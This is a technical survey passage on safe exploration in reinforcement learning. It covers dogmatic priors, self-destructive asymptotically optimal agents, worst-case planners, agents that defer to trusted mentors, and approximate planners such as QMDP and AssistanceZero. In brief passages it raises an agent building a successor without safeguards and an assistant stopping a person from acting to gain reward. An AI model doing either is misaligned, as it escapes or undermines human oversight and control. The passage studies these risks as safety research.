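Leike and Hutter describe two situations in which the threat of hell loses its effect. One is a horizon of a single step, where hell comes too late to matter. The other is ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. There, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible one if the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes. Lasting dependence on the prior is therefore mainly a problem in worlds where something cannot be undone, which are also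 the worlds where safe exploration matters.

The dogmatic prior is hard to dismiss as one that nobody would choose. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Markus Müller tried to find natural Turing machines mathematically, but the attempt ended in a proof that his method has no solution. One could require the programming language to be close to a standard one, but the standard would still have to be chosen. The requirement may also exclude little, because when ε is 1%, a program in the original language needs just seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one.

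The designer of a practical agent can judge a prior by more than program length. She can check what it implies in familiar situations and reject it if it predicts hell on the right arm. This is much harder when a system has acquired its prior through training, because nobody wrote that prior down.

### An agent that must try everything

If priors can prevent exploration, one remedy is to require a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

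Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that meets this demand will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The proof assumes that the environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum reward for ever, and shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent has pulled some lever nine times, disliked the result, and will never pull it again. There is another computable environment that is identical so far, but in which the tenth pull brings maximum reward for ever. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it would never pull the lever again in the second environment either, and would remain well short of the best achievable reward there. It is therefore not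 asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of pulls, and to any computable sequence of actions begun in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The absence of heaven matters because an agent already getting near-maximum reward would have little to gain from the lever. An agent getting less than that tries every such sequence infinitely often. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

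The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it loses the opportunity to do so, which is what "incapacitation" means in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues think the word fits an advanced agent in the real world, because removing every means of self-destruction would also remove much of what else the agent could do. They give the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. The word fits a chess program less well, since the program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. The theorem does not depend on how destruction is defined, because it holds for any event the agent could cause. Either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the opportunity to cause it.

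One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to find out. Still, it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

The theorem does not apply to Bayes-optimal agents, because they are not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues show this with an example that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, the uncertain action is worth trying at the start. It has a 25% chance of giving a reward immediately, and trying it once, then switching to the safe action if it fails, is worth 0.5875 on a scale where always playing safe is worth 0.5.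 Suppose instead that the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that it will never give a reward is then above 99%, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent never tries again, even though the action might start giving rewards at step 101.

An agent with a guarantee for every environment would have to keep exploring. In 2015, Leike and Hutter wrote that one such design has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous. An optimal planner can leave a question unanswered, which keeps it alive. In view of their theorem, Cohen and colleagues call its decision to stop exploring reasonable.

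A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than one that must try everything, but nothing ensures that it strikes the right balance. When a reader of Cohen's post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* suggested that designers should simply prefer Bayes-optimality, Cohen replied that little can be said about how far a Bayesian agent will explore, because that depends on the prior, and almost every policy is optimal for some prior. Cohen would rather have a trusted person do the exploring. Another reader objected that we already know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so a sensible agent needn't prepare for every computable universe. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

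### Assuming the worst about the world

The worst-case agent in the trap experiment avoids choosing a prior on risk. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy proposed in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) as an answer to misspecified priors. An infra-Bayesian agent uses probabilities where it has grounds for them. Where it has none, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, it keeps a set of possibilities without weights and judges each action by the lowest average score it gets under any of them.

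The agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is richer, and a set of possibilities for whether the world is safe or risky. If it gives an arm probability q of being the richer one, the arm's average score is 0.3 + 0.4q in a safe world and 10q less in a risky one. The average is never higher in the risky world, so the agent always plans for that world. This is why its results match those of the Bayesian agent that correctly expects risk. It is also why the agent loses 39.6 points in mostly safe worlds, where it pulls the poorer arm 99 times in a typical run.

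The argument for this way of choosing rests on the complexity of the real world. A Bayesian agent's best guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is true, which Gelb considers extremely unrealistic in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). An agent can't contain a complete model of a world that includes the agent itself. Gelb describes a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias, but the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, with each run twice as long as the last. After 127 flips, the learner gives heads a probability of two thirds, and the next 128 flips are all tails. More data never helps, because none of the learner's hypotheses allows for a pattern.

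Gelb also describes a bet that Bob may take on the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob considers each answer equally likely. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents per round. But a predictor, Omega, knows how he would answer both questions and asks him one that he will get wrong whenever it can. Bob has only a 25% chance of being right about both, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, who uses infra-Bayesianism, considers every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case, betting would lose her money on average, so she declines.

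A Bayesian could decline too. If Bob gave a probability of more than about 10% to Omega choosing against him, he would expect to lose. His mistake was to leave the possibility out, and Ingrid's advantage is that her set included it. But a set can cover many worlds that nobody has described individually. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the chances of a payout before every pull, within 30–70% for one arm and 40–80% for the other. The worst-case agent takes the second arm, which guarantees an average payout chance of at least 40%, and it needs no theory of how the mechanism works. It stays there even if the first arm keeps paying more, which protects it if an opponent is trying to lure it over but otherwise loses it winnings. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over those ranges would pick the same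 arm.

The trap experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than its motivation suggests, because the mistaken Bayesian agent's hypotheses included both types of world. Its only mistake was to give the trap a probability of 1% when 99% was correct. Any prior well above the 4% limit would have made it about as cautious as the worst-case agent. The comparison shows that a pessimistic agent does better than one with a very bad prior when the pessimism is correct.

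Whether pessimism is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are. When most worlds are safe, the median regrets of 39.6 for the worst-case agent and 0.4 for the Bayesian agent overstate the difference, because they don't reflect the rare runs in which the Bayesian agent meets a trap. The average regrets, which include those runs, are about 39 and 7 points. The worst-case agent does better on average than the agent with the 1% prior only if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. To choose between them, a designer has to judge whether the true figure is above 6%, although the worst-case rule was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary. She may still find this easier than choosing an exact prior.

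The choice of set can matter as much as the choice of prior. Suppose a designer adds a third type of world, in which the poorer arm is the trapped one. Once the agent knows which arm pays more, the worst average is −9.3 for the richer arm and −9.7 for the poorer, so it now takes the richer arm, which is the trap in the original risky worlds. An agent allowed to randomise would split its pulls evenly, which still exposes it to the trap on half of them. The addition would hardly affect a Bayesian agent that expected risk and gave the new world a probability of 1%. The worst-case agent cannot treat a possibility as admissible but remote unless the designer goes back to using weights. The theory permits this, since its sets can be combined with ordinary probabilities, but then the weights can be wrong.

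This agent, like the Lavaland robots, is cautious because its objective was changed, so it is not evidence for the claim about expected-reward planners. The experiment is also small. The program handles only problems in which the state never changes, and Aryal and colleagues say that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The theory has no special solution for traps either. Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, considers two possible worlds. In one, going left on the first move leads to heaven and going right leads to hell. In the other, the directions are reversed. No policy does well in both, and the agent can't undo a wrong first move, whatever it learns later. Matolcsi concludes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when traps may exist. Given good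 evidence that left is 99% likely to lead to heaven, an expected-reward planner goes left, while a planner that considers only the worst case rates both moves equally because either might lead to hell.

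## An agent that hands control to a mentor when unsure

An agent that must choose between heaven and hell, with no evidence about which is which, needs help from someone who knows. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give a Bayesian agent one or more mentors. A mentor is a policy that the designer trusts, such as a human operator or an AI system already known to be safe. The agent plans for itself, but when its prospects look bad, it hands control to a mentor. It also does this at random times so that it can learn.

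### Little to gain and much to lose

The true reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number set by the designer. Ebtekar and Cohen measure value as a discounted average per step, so a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1 and a reward of −L at every step has a value of −L.

Suppose L is 999 and the agent has learned that its usual routine reliably earns 0.9. A new plan might earn 1 forever, but the agent assigns probability q to it earning −999 forever instead. The plan's expected value is 1 − 1,000q, so the agent tries it only if q is below 0.01%. If the prior had allowed nothing worse than 0, the agent would have tried it whenever q was below 10%. Golden handcuffs are pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving, and the agent is in a similar position because it already earns nearly the most it thinks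 possible.

The agent still maximises its expected reward. Ebtekar and Cohen change its prior, whereas the designers of the cautious robots in Lavaland changed the objective. A large enough loss can make even a far-fetched hypothesis determine what an expected-reward planner does. This looked like a defect when the robot was deciding whether to shred the papers, but Ebtekar and Cohen make use of it.

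### When a mentor takes over

While no mentor is in charge, the algorithm does the following at each step t:

1. It calculates V, the highest value the agent expects from planning for itself. If V is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), whatever V is, it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that is best under its own belief.

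If L is 999, V falls to −1 when even the safest plan has about a 0.2% chance of leading to −999 forever. An agent that has a familiar routine to fall back on declines the risky plan and doesn't need a mentor.

The agent needs random handovers because it is so cautious that it would hardly explore without them. Leike and Hutter's agent, which never pulled the better arm of a slot machine because it expected hell to follow, could not discover its mistake alone. If a mentor pulled that arm once and nothing terrible happened, that would refute the hell hypothesis. The stretches of mentor control grow longer because a mentor's strategy may take time to produce reward.

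Handovers become rarer, but slowly. The table shows the effect of the random ones alone when γ is 0.99.

| Step | Chance of a random handover | Length of the stretch | Mentors' share of the steps around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

Over an endless run, the safety rule in the algorithm's first step adds at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) handovers in expectation, where w is the prior probability of the true environment. If L is 999, γ is 0.99 and w is 0.1%, the limit is about 690,000 steps. The limit is finite because the agent never receives a negative reward, so hypotheses that keep predicting one in the near future lose probability.

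### Matching the best mentor

The first theorem is about capability: at nearly all steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better. Let dₜ be the agent's shortfall at step t, meaning how much more the best mentor would earn from that point on than the agent will, or zero if the agent will earn more. Then

E[ Σ dₜ² ] = O(T^(2/3) log T)

where the sum runs over the first T steps. It follows that for any ε above zero, the expected number of steps with a shortfall of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order T^(2/3 + ε). A run that is 1,000 times longer has only a little over 100 times as many bad steps, so their share shrinks towards zero.

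The theorem assumes that the true environment has a positive prior probability w and that true rewards are never negative. A low w loosens the bound only a little, because w enters it only through ln(1/w). A large L loosens it much more. One term of the full bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). When L is 999, this term alone exceeds the largest possible total for the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent may do far better than this worst-case limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

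The theorem also compares the agent with its mentors starting from the agent's current situation. If the agent had destroyed everything of value, no mentor could do better from there, and the shortfall would be zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* objects to this kind of measure because it counts an agent as successful even when it is permanently stuck in a terrible state, so protection against catastrophe has to come from the second theorem.

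### Nothing new until a mentor does it

The second theorem covers any event E that a computer program can recognise from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The agent uses a universal prior like AIXI's, which gives some probability to every computable environment. There is then a constant C, which depends on the programming language, such that if

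L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own planning never triggers E before a mentor has triggered it.

The proof relies on the same kind of hypothesis that paralysed Leike and Hutter's agent. For any event E that has not yet happened, the universal prior includes the hypothesis that the world carries on as usual until E occurs and then gives a reward of −L for ever. Nothing the agent sees before E can refute this. The hypothesis is more probable the shorter the description of E, and a large enough L brings the value of any action that triggers E down to −1 or below. Either the agent has a better action or V is at most −1, in which case a mentor takes over.

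The theorem doesn't assume that a human has described the catastrophe to the agent, or even thought of it. Its proof also doesn't assume that the true environment is in the agent's prior. That is an advantage over the risk bound, which gives no protection when the agent assigns the true environment a probability of zero. However, the system's safety still depends on the mentors never triggering the catastrophe themselves.

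If a mentor triggers E, the agent immediately hands control to a mentor, who can take precautions or shut it down. This protection weakens as E recurs. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own planning can't cause any occurrence of E before the 37th. If L only just meets the minimum, the agent's planning could cause the second.

Every extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L, so protecting against an event that takes 20 more bits to describe requires an L about a million times larger. A larger L weakens the capability guarantee. A designer can't calculate the right L, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that recognises an event.

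### Other rules for asking

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already proved a similar result for an agent with a different objective. The agent takes its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst case across these models is best. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, an agent with β at 95% keeps the first three, and an agent with β at 99% keeps all four.

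To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the value that mentor would achieve in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring goes to zero, but they do not say how fast.

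The probability that the agent itself ever causes a given unprecedented event is at most (1 − β)/w_E, where w_E is the prior probability that the world behaves exactly as the true one does until the event and gives zero reward afterwards. If w_E is one in a million, keeping this bound at or below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The bound holds only if the true world is among the agent's models and the event is easy enough to compute.

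One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows a gap in both safety guarantees. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 point and tails only half a point. The agent learns to choose heads more often, which improves on the mentor. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent involved it is certain to happen eventually, however large β is. The theorem still holds because it exempts steps taken by the mentor. If β is close to 1, the mentor's own flip will usually complete E after the agent has made it almost inevitable. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the related difficulty that a mentor has to act safely in situations created by other policies.

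A different approach is to treat the mentor's choices as clues about where the traps are. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers a choice like the one between heaven and hell, in which either action a is safe and b is a trap, or the reverse. If the agent delegates one action to a mentor who never enters a trap, and the mentor takes a, the agent learns that b is the trap.

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each pairing a possible world with a way the advisor might behave in it. It periodically draws one hypothesis from its belief and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise lets the advisor act. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a small threshold η. Discarding them lets the agent take calculated risks, but there is a chance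 of up to η(N − 1) that it will discard the true hypothesis.

As γ approaches 1, Kosoy's limit on average regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the regret limit becomes ten times smaller and the number of delegations becomes roughly ten times larger. The advisor must never enter a trap but needs only a small chance of taking the best action at each step, so the agent can become much better than its advisor. The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list and the number of possible states to be finite.

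These agents all update beliefs about entire worlds, which is rarely feasible. Plaut and colleagues use similarity between situations instead. They assume that if the mentor took an action in one situation, the extra risk of taking it in another is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Their agent keeps a weighted set of policies the mentor might be following and usually acts on one of them. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the present situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor took the proposed action, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

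Similarity alone isn't enough. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. Guessing wrong adds an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025% per step. If the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, although a mentor could have avoided it with certainty.

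The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent needs no prior over worlds, but the proof still requires its hypotheses about the mentor to include the mentor's true policy. The number of queries depends heavily on n, how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over T steps, it grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 queries in a million steps when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10.

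*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this method to agents that must also earn rewards. It starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and compares their total rewards, so if the agent enters a trap, its regret includes everything it could have earned by staying out. Total regret and the number of queries to the mentor both grow more slowly than the length of the run, even when there are infinitely many states. The agent is therefore guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance.

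### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only commit to an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing, while committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most λ points per unit of distance from there.

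The first proof shows why the agent must be careful from the start. Suppose that for every r > 1, the chance that a situation lies further away than r is 1/r. The average distance is then infinite. If the reward for committing at distance r is 1 − λr, an agent that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret, however well it behaves later.

The second proof shows that even a cautious agent can have high regret. Let λ be 1, and suppose a run has 1,000 steps and every situation is at a distance of 1,000. The agent doesn't know whether committing earns 1 point each time (the good case) or loses 999 (the bad case). If it ever commits, it loses at least 999 points in the bad case, and if it never commits, it misses 1,000 points in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is at least about 500 points whatever it does. The same argument works for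 a run of any length T with situations at distance T, so regret grows at least in proportion to T.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm succeeds when situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It always abstains beyond a distance of ln T. Inside that region, it divides the situations into small cells and commits in each one until the evidence shows committing there is harmful. In a run of a million steps with λ at 1, the region extends to about 13.8, so each mistake the algorithm learns from loses at most about 14 points.

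Expected regret is then at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

for fixed λ and noise. The first term comes from learning inside the region and the second from abstaining outside it. With the 1/r distribution, about 7% of situations in the million-step run are outside the region, and the agent gives up whatever it could have earned in them. The average regret per step still goes to zero as T grows, although an agent that committed immediately could have had infinite regret under the same distribution. The algorithm has to know λ, the amount of noise and T in advance. Liaw and Plaut also note that no error in their model is irreparable in every run, because a long enough run makes any finite loss affordable. A permanent trap would not have this property.

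### What the mentor supplies

The risk bound depends on the expected regret of a cautious alternative, which the agent at the slot machine had to estimate using a prior that could be badly wrong. A mentor provides an alternative whose safety doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the agent also hands over control at random, at a rate its prior can't change, so a mentor can still demonstrate an action that the agent wrongly believes is dangerous.

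The safety rule depends on the agent's own calculation of V, which the universal prior is meant to make cautious. But the agent plans as if no mentor would ever intervene, and the algorithm overrides that plan when it hands over control. The design supports only half of the claim that optimal planners explore safely, because the planner avoids what might be catastrophic but the mentors do most of the exploring.

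A mentor has to know just one safe action in each situation, which is easier than recognising every dangerous action. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who only watches and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never carry it out herself.

The most obvious drawback is how much of the mentor's time the agent needs. In the table above, mentors still make 70% of the choices after a million steps. A person couldn't keep up with a fast-acting machine, although a trusted program might. Shorter or rarer handovers would save time but weaken the capability guarantee.

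The mentor must also be competent in situations that may be new to her. Kosoy requires that the advisor never lose long-term value. If a disaster is already approaching, every delay loses some, so only an advisor who is already doing the right thing to stop it would qualify. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it becomes trivial if the mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all where nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

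Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without golden handcuffs. Even a competent mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule this out only if L were large enough for the event "the agent builds such a successor" and no mentor had already built one.

Finally, the agent gives up good plans that have no precedent. Suppose it prescribes medicines, its mentors are doctors, and two drugs that no doctor has combined would cure a disease if taken together. The event "the patient receives both drugs" is easy to describe, so an L large enough to stop the agent from being the first to try a lethal combination of similar complexity would also stop it from trying this one. The agent could still outperform the doctors by choosing more consistently among treatments they already use, as the coin-flipping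 agent did. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors if formal verification can establish that they are safe. In the drug example, a doctor would have to try the combination first and take the risk that the agent avoids. With a large L, doctors might have to prescribe it dozens of times before the agent would do so on its own.

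## Building and language assistants that can only plan approximately

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent considers every computable world, which no real machine can do. People who build working assistants have to replace the belief equation with something easier to compute, and each replacement can weaken the protection that exact planning gives.

A belief can be too large to store, because it needs a separate probability for every hypothesis. Looking ahead adds to the difficulty, because at each step the agent has to consider every action and every observation that might follow. The number of possible histories therefore grows exponentially with the length of the plan. *DESPOT* (2016), which presents a planning algorithm for POMDPs, calls this the "curse of history". With ten actions and ten observations, a ten-step plan has 10²⁰ possible histories. The folder assistant avoided the problem only because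 its belief depended on a single number, the lead. Laidlaw and colleagues cite proofs from 1987 and 2003 that planning under this kind of uncertainty is intractable in general. The later proof shows that no algorithm can solve every such problem when the horizon is unlimited.

### Three shortcuts in the folder problem

In the folder problem, the right deletion earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 100, and each question loses 1. An exact planner asks until one folder leads by three answers, which gives an expected return of 5.16 points.

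A best-guess planner picks the most probable hypothesis and plans as if it were certain. At even odds it picks one at random, expects 10 points from deleting that folder, and has no reason to lose a point by asking a question. It is wrong half the time and averages −45 points. Posterior sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the belief, also deletes at once and averages the same score.

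The two methods differ once there is some evidence. If two colleagues have already volunteered the same answer, the best-guess planner is wrong 3.0% of the time and posterior sampling 5.9%, because posterior sampling sometimes draws the less likely hypothesis. Neither method asks questions. Posterior sampling can still learn well where the agent sees its reward and mistakes do little harm, since a wrong deletion would show it which folder the owner wanted to keep. Here, the agent would learn this only after deleting her work.

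The third shortcut is QMDP, the one from the maze, which assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. It calculates each action's value under each hypothesis as if the agent knew that hypothesis to be true, then averages these values over the belief. Asking is worth −1 + 10 = 9 points because QMDP assumes the assistant will know the right folder afterwards. Deleting the favoured folder is worth 10 − 110e, where e is the chance that it is the wrong one, so deleting beats asking only when e is below 0.91%. That chance is 3.0% at a lead of two and 0.55% at a lead of three, so QMDP deletes at a lead of three, just like the exact planner.

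The match is partly luck, because QMDP overrates each question by treating the answer as conclusive, and so may ask too many. If the wrong deletion loses 10,000 points, QMDP waits for a lead of six when five would be best, although this lowers its expected return by only about 0.02 points.

The flaw becomes serious if the assistant can also wait, which earns 0 points and teaches it nothing. QMDP values actions as if the uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so it values waiting at 10 points, asking at 9 and deleting at less than 10. The assistant therefore waits, and because its belief doesn't change, it keeps waiting forever. Discounting doesn't fix this. With γ at 0.95 and even odds, QMDP still values waiting most, at 9.5 points, compared with 8.5 for asking and −45 for deleting.

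| Planner | Behaviour | Chance of a wrong deletion | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Asks until the lead is three | 0.55% | 5.16 |
| Best guess | Deletes at once | 50% | −45 |
| Posterior sampling | Deletes at once | 50% | −45 |
| QMDP | Asks until the lead is three | 0.55% | 5.16 |
| QMDP with a free wait | Waits for ever | 0% | 0 |

Waiting is harmless in this example, but a deadline would change that. If the assistant had to delete a folder on the tenth step, QMDP would wait nine times and then guess which one to delete.

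These failures raise the risk bound, (ρ + δ)/C, by increasing δ, the planner's shortfall from the optimum. For the best-guess planner, δ is 50.16 points. Adding the exact planner's regret (ρ = 4.84) and dividing by C = 110 gives a bound of 50%, which equals the best-guess planner's actual risk. For QMDP with a free wait, δ is 5.16 and the bound is 9.1%, although the actual risk is zero. The same shortfall could come from destroyed work or from missed opportunities, so a designer who knows only δ has to allow for destroyed work.

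### Hypotheses the planner never draws

Many planners draw a random sample of hypotheses from their belief instead of listing every one. Suppose the robot in the study assigns a 0.1% probability to the papers being a manuscript, and shredding a manuscript would lose 100,000 points. The expected loss from shredding is 100 points, so an exact planner would give up 1 point to ask. A planner that draws 100 hypotheses has a 90% chance of drawing none in which the papers matter, in which case it shreds them.

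Averaged over possible samples, the planner falls short of the optimum by about 90 points, and the risk bound is about 0.09%. The bound is small because manuscripts are rare, but if the papers are a manuscript, the robot has a 90% chance of destroying it.

The robot's estimates improve slowly as it draws more samples. It would need about 4,600 draws to reduce the chance of missing the hypothesis to 1%, and more to estimate the hypothesis's probability well. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), which estimates a robot's chance of a collision, gives the relative error as roughly 1/√(mp), where m is the number of draws and p is the probability of the event. If p is 0.1%, an estimate accurate to about 10% takes 100,000 draws.

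The paper's remedy is importance sampling, which draws rare events more often than they would occur and weights each draw to correct for this. The robot could draw the manuscript hypothesis half the time and weight each of those draws by 0.002. It would then almost never miss the hypothesis, and its estimate of the expected loss would still be right on average. But somebody has to know which hypotheses are dangerous before the robot can draw them more often.

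*DESPOT* reduces the search by following only the histories that occur in K sampled scenarios. With ten actions, ten steps and 500 scenarios, the search tree has at most about 5 × 10¹² nodes, compared with 10²⁰ for the full tree. The algorithm also penalises large, complicated policies, because a plan may fit the sampled scenarios too closely. The penalty cannot make up for a scenario that is missing from the sample. If no sampled scenario contains a manuscript, for example, shredding is both the simplest plan and the best one for the sample.

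A planner can also prepare for errors in its model of the world. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes Robust Sparse Sampling, a sample-based method that plans for the worst model in a set. In two test domains where the agent's model was wrong, it had far fewer catastrophic failures and higher returns than the ordinary version. Like the Lavaland robots, it is cautious because its objective was changed, and it protects only against models in the set.

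### Asking an expert when the expected loss is high

Doshi-Velez and colleagues built their question-asking agent for problems too large to solve exactly. It keeps a sample of possible models, each with its own rewards and dynamics, and solves each one approximately. It asks an expert what to do when every action's expected loss exceeds the penalty for asking. The answer also counts as evidence against models whose solutions favor a different action, so the agent can learn about a disaster without causing one. The expert never has to give the reward as a number, which people often do badly.

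In a small dialogue problem with four possible reward levels, standard POMDP methods, which plan more fully, could find a good policy, and the simpler expected-loss rule did about as well. Letting the system ask questions hardly changed the typical score but greatly reduced its spread. With 48 candidate models instead of four, the standard methods produced poor policies.

They then tested the rule on six standard problems with 2 to 26 states. The agent had to learn the rewards, the effects of its actions and the reliability of its observations. It used 50 sampled models at a time, allowed for a 30% chance that the expert was wrong, and drew new models after every 100 interactions. Its final rewards were higher than those of an agent that could not ask questions, by 60 points in the tiger problem and 125 in a grid world. It generally asked fewer questions as it learned. Its performance sometimes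 dipped in problems that needed exact sequences of moves.

These results do not show that 50 samples are enough to prevent rare disasters. The theory suggested more than 3,000 even with a perfect solver for each model, and 50 independent draws would miss a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis 95% of the time. The sample size in the guarantee grows with the square of the possible loss. By the same inequality, the folder problem needs about 18,000 samples to estimate the expected loss to within 1 point with 95% confidence, or about 1.5 million if the wrong deletion loses 1,000 points instead of 100. An exact planner would need only one or two more questions to handle the larger loss.

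The rule also has QMDP's weakness. If waiting carries no penalty and γ is 0.95, waiting appears to lose only half a point under either hypothesis. That is less than the 1-point penalty for asking the expert, so the agent waits forever. A designer could prevent this by adding a penalty for delay.

### A building assistant with too many goals to list

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only when there were few possible goals, usually fewer than 20. Laidlaw and colleagues tried one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of the video game *Minecraft*, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The assistant can move, place a block or break one. Each correct change to the building earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them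 1.

The researchers first used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it receives. PPO easily learned to build a house whose plan it could see, but not to help build one whose plan was hidden. The reward was noisy because it also depended on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about the plan could lose points. Early in training, the assistant mainly learned that placing and breaking blocks usually went wrong, so it came to do almost nothing.

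The assistant did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing the right blocks. They warn that rewarding only the assistant's actions could be dangerous, because it might earn more reward if it stopped the person from acting and did the work itself.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to build. A neural network with a memory of past actions predicts which action the assistant should take, how much reward will follow, what the plan contains, and what the person will do next. A tree search then simulates possible futures. At each step of a simulation, it chooses an action for the assistant, samples a likely response from the person, scores the result by averaging over the predicted plans, and updates the predictions from the new history. After many simulations, it favours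 the actions it tried most often. The network trains on the search's choices and on the actual plans, which the training program can access.

The prediction of the plan replaces an exact belief. It gives a probability for each type of block at each location, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities alone cannot represent a fact like "the walls are either all brick or all wood". The search partly makes up for this by updating the probabilities at every location after each simulated action, so it can account for the fact that if the person placed a single brick, it would reveal the material of the whole wall.

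The table gives the results with a simulated person who imitates human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, so the improvement came from what it had learned by searching during training. In a smaller test, a version without memory contributed nothing, as expected, since it could not accumulate evidence about the plan.

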